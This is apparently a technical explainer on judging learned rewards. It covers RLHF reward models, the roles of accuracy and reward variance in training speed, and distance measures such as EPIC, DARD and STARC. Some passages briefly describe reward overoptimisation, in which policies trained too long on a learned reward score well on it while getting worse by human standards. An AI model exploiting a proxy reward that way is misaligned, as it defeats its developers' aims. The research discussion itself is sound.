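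On cheetah-run, by contrast, R4's reward is clearly less well aligned than those of the three preference methods, yet its policies achieved about 50% higher returns. If the alignment scores measured only reward error, the explanation would have to be that R4's reward is worse but easier to optimise.

The policies trained on the preference methods' rewards seem to have levelled off at a lower return, rather than just learning more slowly. Slower learning should have made their curves rise later and so lowered the ratio of area under the curve to final return, but that ratio is between 78 and 80 for all four methods. The policies might have been stuck, which is still a shortfall, or their rewards might have favoured a slower way of running.

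The alignment scores also come from different sets of runs, because Kharyal and colleagues scored each method on the runs from its own training. A reward can rank clumsy runs correctly and the best ones wrongly, so its score depends on the mix of runs. R4 may have made most of its mistakes among poor runs, where they would do little damage to the final policy. R4 also collected feedback on a different schedule and chose its clips differently, so the rewards were not the only difference between methods. The Cheetah-run result therefore can't separate the effects of these differences, but it does show that a better alignment score does not always come with a better policy.

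## Reward models for language models: accuracy and speed of training

On cheetah-run, a reward that ranked runs less accurately led to better policies. The same happens with language models, which respond to a question or instruction (the prompt) with text. Developers often improve them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between two answers instead of two clips. The learned reward, called a reward model, is a second network that scores any answer to any prompt, and the language model is the policy trained on it.

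The usual algorithms are policy-gradient methods such as PPO, RLOO and GRPO. In outline, they sample answers from the policy, then make an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt and less likely if it scores below. Most developers also penalise moving far from the initial policy (the KL penalty) and stop after a few passes through the prompts. Stopping early helps because longer training on a fixed reward model often makes the answers worse by human standards, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. Because training is so short, the speed of learning matters a great deal.

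Potential shaping has little effect here. A reward model scores only finished answers, so the whole answer counts as one action and the episode ends after it. The potential at the end of an episode is zero, so shaping adds the same constant, −Φ(x), to the score of every answer to prompt x. The average score for that prompt shifts by the same amount, so each answer's score relative to the average is unchanged. Differences in training speed come mainly from how far apart reward models score the answers the policy is likely to write, which can vary even among models that favour the same answers.

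### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, compare two properties of a reward model r. Its accuracy is the share of answer pairs that it puts in the same order as the ground-truth reward. Its reward variance for a policy and a prompt x is

Var = E[(r(x, y) − V)²],

where y is an answer drawn from the policy and V is the average score of such answers. This equals half the expected squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn independently.

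A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders answers, while the variance of its scores depends only on how far apart they are and how often the policy writes each answer. Suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. A reward model that scores the good answer 0.51 and the bad one 0.50 has perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.000025. A model that scores the good answer 0 and the bad one 1 has an accuracy of zero and a variance of 0.25.

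Doubling all of a reward model's scores quadruples their variance, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. They sample ten answers to each of 500 prompts, subtract the mean of all 5,000 scores and divide by their standard deviation. The total variance is then 1, and the average reward variance is the share of it that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt.

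This allows shaping to affect the comparison again. Suppose a reward model scores two equally likely answers to an easy prompt 0.90 and 0.91, and two answers to a hard prompt 0.10 and 0.11. Nearly all the variation is between prompts, so after normalisation the two answers to each prompt are only 0.025 apart. If each prompt's average is subtracted first, which is potential shaping, they are 2 apart after the same normalisation. Equivalent reward models can therefore have very different normalised variances.

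### Why low variance slows training

The simplest case is a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every answer to every prompt and turns these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. If training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps, the number for answer y changes at the rate π(y)[r(x, y) − V]. For a single prompt and no KL penalty, the average score then rises at the rate

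Σ π(y)²[r(x, y) − V]²,

summed over all answers. Since π(y)² is never larger than π(y), this rate is at most the reward variance. If the variance is close to zero, the policy hardly moves.

That argument covers a single moment, and the variance might grow quickly afterwards. Razin and colleagues' first theorem limits how fast this can happen. It covers any policy that writes an answer piece by piece and chooses each piece with a softmax, as language models do. The time until the average reward rises by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

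(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is that of the initial policy. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as the gradient, so the slope can't steepen quickly. The bound holds for the ground-truth reward as well as the reward model's score, because a policy that barely changes can't improve much by any measure.

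A thousandfold drop in variance thus raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound also depends on the length of the answers and on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters, which can vary during training. Because it is only a lower bound, high variance allows fast learning but does not guarantee it.

Their second theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy much more slowly than a very inaccurate one. For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which a given gain in ground-truth reward takes arbitrarily long. There is also a reward model that orders almost every pair of answers incorrectly, yet achieves the same gain in a time of order 1/p, where p is the initial probability of some sufficiently good answer. With 1,000 possible answers, this model orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly.

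The construction uses two reward models. The accurate model ranks all answers correctly, but their scores lie within a tiny interval. The inaccurate model gives the good answer a score of 1 and all others scores near zero, in the wrong order. Training on the inaccurate model leads quickly to the good answer, which need not be the best one, so this model may still have a reward error. The full version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. It is therefore a reason not to judge models by accuracy alone, but not a reason to prefer inaccurate ones.

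The third theorem shows that a reward model that trains one policy quickly can train another very slowly. Suppose two answers are both good, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A policy that often writes the first answer learns quickly from the first reward model and can take arbitrarily long with the second. The reverse holds for a policy that often writes the second answer. In the theorem, both kinds of policy start with the same ground-truth reward, so the difference in speed doesn't come from one kind being better to begin with.

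The second and third theorems assume tabular policies and exact gradients, and their guarantees of fast learning also require a small KL penalty. Updating a tabular policy on one answer doesn't directly change the numbers it stores for other answers, whereas updating a neural network also affects how it treats similar answers and prompts. Real algorithms also estimate the gradient from a few sampled answers, so experiments are needed to show whether these effects matter in practice.

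### An accurate reward model that trains slowly

Razin and colleagues' main experiment trains Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The reward model ArmoRM serves as the ground truth in place of human judges, a common substitute in this research. The researchers trained five other reward models on preferences that followed ArmoRM's scores. The answers came from the policy itself (on-policy) for some prompts and from an existing dataset (off-policy) for the rest.

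The sixth reward model is the ground-truth reward with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts. It ranks the answers to every prompt correctly, but on that half their scores barely differ.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Trained on 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
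| Trained on 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Trained on 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Trained on 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |

They then trained the policy on each of these rewards with RLOO, three times each. After one epoch, which in their software covers half the prompts, the gain in ground-truth reward correlated at 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with on-policy accuracy. It correlated most strongly, at 0.940, with the average of variance and overall accuracy. Training on the perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones.

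For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the ground-truth reward. With longer training, the ground-truth return under learned rewards levelled off sooner and could decline. The wrong but easy reward C showed the same pattern in the earlier example with two budgets.

The accuracy figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correlations rest on only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to make training slow. The five trained models rank in the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy, so only the artificial model separates the two properties.

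That model has the same best answers as the ground truth but is not equivalent to it either. Equivalence requires one scale factor for all prompts, and here the factor is 0.001 on half of them and 1 on the rest. A policy that does well only on the first half can therefore score higher than another policy under the ground truth but lower under this model. A perfectly accurate model can also reorder policies that mix answers to a single prompt. Suppose three answers are worth 1, 0.9 and 0. A policy that always writes the second earns 0.9, and one that chooses evenly between the first and third earns 0.5. A reward model that scores the answers 1, 0.1 and 0 ranks them correctly, but under it the policy that always writes the second answer scores 0.1 and the mixed policy scores 0.5.

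Without a KL penalty, the artificial model would have no reward error, and its whole loss would be optimisation shortfall. But the experiment included a penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. The best policy for the penalised score multiplies each answer's initial probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/0.05). When two answers' scores differ by 0.001, this changes their relative probability by only 2%. On the prompts with shrunken scores, the best policy is therefore almost the same as the initial one, and longer training would help there only if what the policy learned on other prompts carried over. Razin and colleagues report that varying the coefficient did not noticeably change the trends, so the penalty is probably not the main cause of the loss.

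### Does variance predict the gain elsewhere?

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment in four versions with the smaller Pythia-1B. The table gives the correlations after one epoch.

| Experiment | Variance and training-score gain | Variance and ground-truth gain | On-policy accuracy and ground-truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
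| Pythia-1B, initial policy closer to the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1B, another ground truth | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-1B, another normalisation | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Variance still predicts how fast the policy raises the score it is trained on, but it predicts the ground-truth gain much less well than in the main experiment. The negative correlation with on-policy accuracy disappears.

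The last row is odd because the six models' training scores rose at different speeds even though the quantity in the first theorem was equal for all of them. For that version, Razin and colleagues divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance, which gave all the models the same average variance in training. The correlations use the variances from before this step, so something correlated with the original variance must explain the different speeds, perhaps how unevenly a model's variance is spread over the prompts.

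A further experiment used four public reward models and six initial policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, but it gave the lowest ground-truth gain for four of them and the second lowest for the other two. It was also the least accurate on the policies' own answers. For the Pythia-1B policy, the reward model with the lowest variance (0.405) produced the highest gain, although the difference from the second highest was within the noise. High variance speeds up training towards the answers that the reward model scores highly, so it helps only if those answers are good.

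The best reward model also differed between policies, as the third theorem suggests it can. RM-Tulu-V2-8B came first for one version of Llama-3.2-1B and last for another, though its score on the benchmark RewardBench was 74.5 in both cases.

Razin and colleagues found that multiplying all scores by a constant to raise their variance left the trends unchanged, and they note that it also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) instead adjusts the scores within each group of sampled answers to increase their variance while keeping their order and mean. The method is meant for GRPO, which in its standard form divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. That division cancels any uniform scaling, so the adjustment can help only by changing the relative gaps between scores, which means the adjusted reward is no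 longer equivalent to the original.

### When a wrong score speeds up learning

A policy can also get stuck on a mediocre answer. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, using a ground-truth reward of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others.

Suppose the initial policy writes the best answer with probability 0.01, the mediocre one with probability 0.91 and a bad one with probability 0.08. The average reward is 0.658. By the rate given above, the number for the best answer rises at 0.01 × (1 − 0.658) = 0.0034, and the number for the mediocre answer rises at 0.91 × (0.8 − 0.658) = 0.129, about 38 times as fast. The policy concentrates on the mediocre answer, so the reward variance falls sharply and progress nearly stops.

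If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the average reward falls to −0.98, the number for the best answer rises at 0.0198, and the number for the mediocre answer falls. The policy then moves directly toward the best answer. The initial reward variance is only 0.04 under this reward model, compared with 0.24 under the ground truth, so a prediction based on initial variance would have favoured the wrong one.

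Shang and colleagues prove that learning from the ground truth can take arbitrarily longer than learning from the wrong score if the best answer is rare enough. Their assumptions include exact gradients and a single prompt. If p is the best answer's initial probability, learning takes time of at least order p^(−14/13) from the ground truth and at most order p^(−1) from the wrong score. The ratio of these bounds grows by less than a factor of three when p becomes a million times smaller, though the real gap may be larger.

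They also found the effect in ordinary training. They asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. Under both rewards, only answers that follow both instructions get the top score, so neither has any reward error. When the initial policy followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit, but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally likely at first, both rewards tended to work well. Partial credit can still be necessary when the policy almost never produces a fully correct answer.

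### What accuracy benchmarks predict

Accuracy is enough when the reward model is not used for training. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model does better here than a perfectly accurate one, since it always selects the best of the N answers, however close their scores are.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured both uses. In most of its benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with results on seven tasks when the reward model chose among 16 answers.

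Malik and colleagues then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The benchmark helped to identify poor reward models, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar final results, close to the 60.3 of a policy trained directly on the same preferences without a reward model. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint from runs over a range of settings. This gives every reward model a favourable amount of training and hides any later decline, which may have helped to make the results similar.

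Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. It also dropped when their training prompts differed. A mismatched reward model may give the policy's answers scores that are too similar, which would slow training, or rank the answers wrongly, which would be a reward error.

Other comparisons also find that accuracy is a weak guide to training results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation between the two and notes that reward models of similar accuracy can produce quite different policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its own scores and results after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks. All its rank correlations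 are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that each was calculated from only six reward models, too few to establish such differences.

Shang and colleagues ran one of the larger tests, training four language models on each of 13 reward models. They tried a modified accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answers all score below the policy's current average, since training would not make those answers more likely. The modified accuracy usually predicted the ground-truth gain better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the policy's training prompts did.

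*R-Align* (2026) reports a far stronger result for generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement. Accuracy predicted training results poorly, but a score that also checks the reward model's reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with training results on one dataset. A reward model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason may misjudge the new answers that training produces, so this score may detect reward errors that accuracy misses.

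The most direct test is retraining evaluation with human judges. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the gold standard but consider it too expensive for routine use. They ran it once, on a crowdsourcing platform, to see which of 12 cheaper measures best predicted the outcome.

The result of even that test depends on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained with two judges that reason before giving a verdict, one specially trained for judging and one off the shelf. The policy trained with the specially trained judge peaked at a quality rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge. When the judges gave only a verdict, the policy trained with the specially trained judge stayed ahead throughout, with a peak of 961 against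 476.

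## Comparing rewards directly after removing shaping and scale

Researchers can compare a learned reward with the ground truth directly, one transition at a time, without training a policy. A useful comparison has to remove shaping and scale first, because equivalent rewards can give very different numbers for the same transition. A small difference between the raw rewards can also mislead. Skalse and colleagues point out that a tiny reward is numerically close to its own negative, although the two order all policies in opposite ways.

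### EPIC in three steps

Gleave and colleagues call their distance Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It requires a coverage distribution, a weighted set of transitions on which to compare the two rewards. EPIC canonicalises both rewards, correlates the results, and converts the correlation into a distance.

Canonicalisation maps all rewards that differ by shaping to one standard representative. For each transition it computes

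C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where A is a random action and S and S′ are two states drawn independently from the same distribution. The formula is easier to read if m(s) stands for the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are both random, and M for the average of m(s) over all states. Then

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

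So EPIC shapes the reward once more, with m as the potential, and subtracts a constant. To see why this removes any earlier shaping, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R and write Φ̄ for the average potential. Then m(s) changes by γΦ̄ − Φ(s), and M changes by γΦ̄ − Φ̄. The four terms of C(R) change by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′), Φ(s) − γΦ̄ and γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄,

which add up to zero.

The next step is to calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation, so this step removes scale. The distance is then

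D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for opposite ones. The square root ensures that the distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third reward is never shorter than the direct route. This is useful when the ground truth is expensive to query. If a researcher fits a cheap stand-in that lies within 0.05 of it, a learned reward can be at most 0.05 further from the ground truth than from the stand-in.

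In a two-state example, the agent can move from either state, A or B, to either state. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and all four transitions have equal weight. The reward R gives 1 for entering or staying in B. R′ adds shaping to R, with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. A third reward, W, is wrong because it rewards only moving from A to B.

| Transition | R | R′ | W | C(R) | C(R′) | C(W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
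| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

Under R′, the average reward is 5 for leaving A and −5 for leaving B, and M is 0. The canonical reward for moving from A to B is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 = 0.5, the same as for R.

Before canonicalisation, R has a correlation of 0.71 with R′ and 0.58 with W. The corresponding distances are 0.38 and 0.46, so the equivalent reward R′ looks almost as far from R as the wrong reward W does. After canonicalisation, the correlations are 1 and 0.10, and the distances are 0 and 0.67. W should be farther from R because its best policy alternates between the states, entering B on every other step, and under R this earns about half as much reward as staying in B.

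In larger tasks, Gleave and colleagues estimate the averages from samples. On PointMass, where an agent moves along a line, a quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds. They estimate that training policies on the same rewards with PPO would have taken over four hours, even with only three seeds.

They also tried using gradient descent, instead of a formula, to search for the nearest equivalent reward. On PointMass, this method gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards because the search failed to find the right potential. The method avoids optimising a policy but requires optimising a potential, which is also difficult.

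### What a small distance guarantees

Let R be the ground truth and R̂ the learned reward, and write π_R and π_R̂ for their optimal policies. For finite tasks with discounting, Gleave and colleagues prove that

J(π_R) − J(π_R̂) ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where J is the ground-truth return and ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the ground-truth rewards. The left-hand side is the reward error. The right-hand side doesn't depend on a training algorithm, a budget or a starting policy, so a small enough distance rules out a large reward error however hard the reward is to learn.

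The coverage condition requires that, at every time step, neither optimal policy makes any transition with a probability greater than K times that transition's weight in the coverage distribution. If the learned reward's optimal policy uses a transition with zero weight, no K satisfies the condition and the theorem doesn't apply. A uniform distribution over all transitions always satisfies the condition, but K can then be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The bound is tightest when the coverage distribution resembles the behaviour of the two optimal policies, which researchers usually don't know.

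The bound also holds in untested environments that meet the coverage condition, because neither the canonicalisation nor the correlation uses the transition function.

The bound is very loose as a numerical estimate, though. For R and W in the two-state example, K is 4 and the right-hand side exceeds 300, although no policy can earn more than 10 and the real reward error is about 5. In practice, the theorem is more useful as a proof that the reward error goes to zero as the distance does.

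The distance can't give a lower bound on lost return that holds in every environment. Gleave and colleagues describe an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. Every policy then has the same expected return, so optimising a policy for even a completely wrong reward loses nothing.

### Distances and returns in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts how well trained policies do, using PointMaze, in which a simulated point steers around a wall to reach a goal. They learned one reward by regression on ground-truth reward values and another from simulated preferences. Two more came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which a reward model learns to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from the current policy's behaviour while the policy learns to imitate the expert. One AIRL reward depended only on the state, and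 the other on both state and action.

They measured each reward's distance from the ground truth on transitions from a random policy, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward with PPO for a million steps, using nine seeds, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return of AIRL's own policy | Return after retraining | Return after retraining, wall moved |
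|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distances separate the two good rewards from the two bad ones, whichever set of transitions they come from. They do so for the altered maze as well, although all the transitions came from the original one. With only four learned rewards, this is a coarse test. (A fifth reward, which Gleave and colleagues built to fool the distance, did fool it on two of the three sets.)

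The finer differences in return don't follow the distances. In the altered maze, policies trained on the preference reward did better than those trained on the ground truth, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (−5.22 to −4.88 against −7.14 to −5.82). The policies trained on the ground truth therefore had an optimisation shortfall there. A distance that ignores learning speed can't and shouldn't predict such a result.

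It is unclear whether the state-only AIRL reward is wrong or just hard to learn from. The policy trained alongside it earned −5.43, about as much as an expert, while new policies trained on the frozen reward earned −27.3. Gleave and colleagues suggest the reward is reasonable on the transitions its own policy makes but not on those a policy makes while learning from scratch. As with the HalfCheetah rewards that McKinney and colleagues studied, the reward may guide learning poorly or have false peaks.

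Several facts point to a wrong reward. Shaping and scale can't explain a distance of 0.40 to 0.57, because EPIC removes both. PPO succeeded with the same million steps on the ground truth, regression and preference rewards, and it had also trained AIRL's own policy. The nine new policies earned almost exactly the same return, and the confidence interval is −27.3 at both ends. If they had failed because exploration was hard, some would probably have found the goal.

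This is inconclusive, because all nine could have become stuck in the same poor solution, and a large distance can occur without any reward error. As with HalfCheetah, it would help to know whether the new policies collected more learned reward than AIRL's own policy does. If they did, the reward favours the wrong behaviour.

A large distance might also come from the way EPIC canonicalises rewards. The averages in m(s) include transitions between states that no action connects, and a learned reward can be arbitrary on these transitions. The problem is more serious for rewards that depend on both states in a transition, because a state-only reward takes one state as input at a time, and neither input is new if both states were in its training data.

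### Using the dynamics: DARD

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data contain such an event, so the learned reward for it is probably meaningless, yet EPIC averages over many transitions of this kind. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to draw next states that the agent could plausibly reach:

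C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state reached by taking a random action from s, and S″ is one reached by taking a random action from s′. Shaping cancels as it does in EPIC, and the last step is again the Pearson distance. The final term still pairs S′ with S″, which may not be directly connected because S″ follows from s′, not S′. The two states are usually close together, though, and shaping cancels only if S″ has the same distribution in both terms where it appears.

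Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in a version of the Reacher arm task. The table shows distances computed on transitions from a random policy, and returns averaged over five seeds. The regression model learned from the shaped reward. The noisy reward equals the shaped one except on impossible transitions, where it is random.

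| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, noisy on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

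The noisy reward behaves exactly like the shaped reward in any environment with these dynamics. Its DARD distance from the ground truth is 0, but its EPIC distance is above 0.5. EPIC has a similar problem with the regression rewards. When Wulfe and colleagues fitted another regression model to randomly paired states, so that its training data included impossible transitions, its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls was only 0.014.

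In Bouncing Balls, the shaped reward is at distance 0 from the ground truth by both measures, but policies trained on it earned 25% more than policies trained on the ground truth. With the ground-truth policies as the reference and a baseline of 0, their normalised return would be 1.25.

In Reacher, EPIC places the preference reward closer to the ground truth than the regression reward, although policies trained on the preference reward did far worse. DARD ranks the two correctly, but its distances are too close to predict the large gap in returns: 0.050 for the regression reward, which had a return of 82, and 0.064 for the preference reward, which had a return of 33.

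Wulfe and colleagues judge a distance by how well it agrees with these returns. But the returns include the optimisation shortfall, which a distance between rewards is supposed to exclude. If the preference reward in Reacher is close to right but hard to optimise, a distance that placed it far from the ground truth would agree better with the returns but measure the reward less accurately.

DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay the same when someone uses the reward, whereas EPIC allows for any change. DARD also works badly when neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, because subtracting similar numbers leaves mostly noise. In the original PointMaze, Wulfe and colleagues measured a DARD distance of 0.195 for a regression reward, compared with an EPIC distance of 0.015. When they made each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring rewards differed more, the DARD distance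 fell to 0.016.

### STARC and its two bounds

Skalse and colleagues criticise DARD because rewards for impossible transitions can still affect it and because it has no regret bound. Their approach, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), is a family of distances. Each one canonicalises both rewards, divides each result by a measure of its size, and measures the distance between the two standardised rewards.

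STARC's canonicalisation has to remove S′-redistribution as well as shaping. In the version they call Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), they choose a fixed policy π, such as the uniformly random one, and compute

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′) − V^π(s)],

where V^π(s) is the return that π earns from state s under R, and S′ follows the environment's real transition probabilities. Shaping R with Φ lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), so the potential cancels. Averaging over S′ removes any redistribution, because only the expected reward of each action remains. The result is the advantage of each action over the fixed policy's usual behaviour. It resembles the optimal advantage A* that people's judgements of regret can reveal, except that computing it doesn't require an optimal policy.

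After canonicalisation, a common choice is to divide each c(R) by the square root of the sum of its squares, then take the straight-line distance between the two results. A reward that is zero after canonicalisation stays zero. In the two-state example, with a policy that goes to A or B with equal probability, VAL gives the same canonical rewards as EPIC.

In the corridor with the charging dock, two rewards that disagree only about the impossible jump from cell 0 to the dock have a STARC distance of 0 but an EPIC distance above 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order in the given environment. This property is an advantage only if the dynamics will stay the same.

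Skalse and colleagues then bound the harm from optimising one reward in place of another. Take any two policies such that R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Every STARC distance d has a constant U, which may depend on the environment, such that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

If R₁ is the ground truth and R₂ the learned reward, this bound limits how much ground-truth return can be lost by switching to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The loss is expressed as a fraction of the range in ground-truth return between the best and worst policies. EPIC's published bound covers only optimal policies, but this one covers all policies. So if further training raises the return under the learned reward, the ground-truth return can fall by no more than the bound.

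They also prove a lower bound. For another constant L > 0, there is always some pair of policies, ordered in the same way by R₂, with a loss of at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂). A large distance therefore means that the learned reward gets some pair of policies badly wrong. Both may be poor policies that no successful training run would end with, so the learned reward's optimal policy may still be good, and the result doesn't give a lower bound on the reward error.

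Any other distance with both an upper and a lower bound of this kind must agree with STARC to within constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC. That is true in the worst case, but constant factors can matter a great deal when deciding which of two learned rewards is better.

### The objection to EPIC's bound

EPIC's bound on the loss scales with ‖R‖₂, the size of the ground-truth rewards. Skalse and colleagues object that ‖R‖₂ can be huge even if the best and worst policies earn almost the same. In the two-state example, R and R′ define the same task, but ‖R′‖₂ is ten times ‖R‖₂, so the bound is ten times weaker when R′ is the ground truth.

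A researcher could avoid that weakness by applying the bound to a less heavily shaped equivalent of R′. The problem caused by large rewards on impossible transitions is harder to avoid. Suppose the ground truth in the corridor gives 1 for entering the dock by the ordinary route and 100 for the impossible jump, while the learned reward gives −1 for the ordinary route and 100 for the jump. With all pairs of cells weighted equally, the large reward that both functions give the jump dominates the correlation, and the EPIC distance is only about 0.01. But a robot that optimises the learned reward never docks, so it gets none of the available return.

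This doesn't contradict EPIC's theorem, because the 100 makes ‖R‖₂ so large that the loss stays within the bound. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has no bound relative to the range of possible returns, whatever the dynamics. By contrast, the jump doesn't affect STARC, under which these two rewards are exact opposites.

They compared 223 measures in randomly generated environments with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards, they correlated each measure with the regret from following one reward's optimal policy when the other reward was the true one. Because this regret is defined using optimal policies, the test avoids the circularity of checking a distance against the returns of trained policies.

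| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL, same norms as EPIC | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL, sums of absolute values | 0.873 |

VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations of size measure and final distance. Those two choices also matter, and when both were poor, EPIC's canonicalisation had a correlation of only 0.052. The ranking of these measures may be different for learned rewards than for random rewards in small random environments.

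STARC needs the fixed policy's value function, which researchers can compute exactly only in small environments. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that estimating it can take as much computation as finding a policy, the step a direct comparison was meant to avoid. The computation is a real drawback, but evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding one. A fixed policy doesn't have to discover anything, so a sparse reward can't leave it stuck far from the goal as it can a learner. The comparison is still subject to error in the estimated values.

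### When most transitions are missing

The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes EPIC, DARD and STARC as especially suitable for offline evaluation when a dataset with ground-truth rewards is available. Such a dataset may contain only a small share of the transitions a method needs. A 10×10 grid has 10,000 pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues study what happens when the rewards for all other pairs are unknown.

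EPIC's cancellation requires S and S′ to have the same distribution. If they don't, canonicalisation leaves a remainder of γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)]. This remainder is the same for every transition, so on its own it can't affect a Pearson correlation. The errors come from missing data. If the average for each state covers only the few next states in the sample, part of the potential is not cancelled, and the amount differs from one state to another, so equivalent rewards no longer have the same canonical form.

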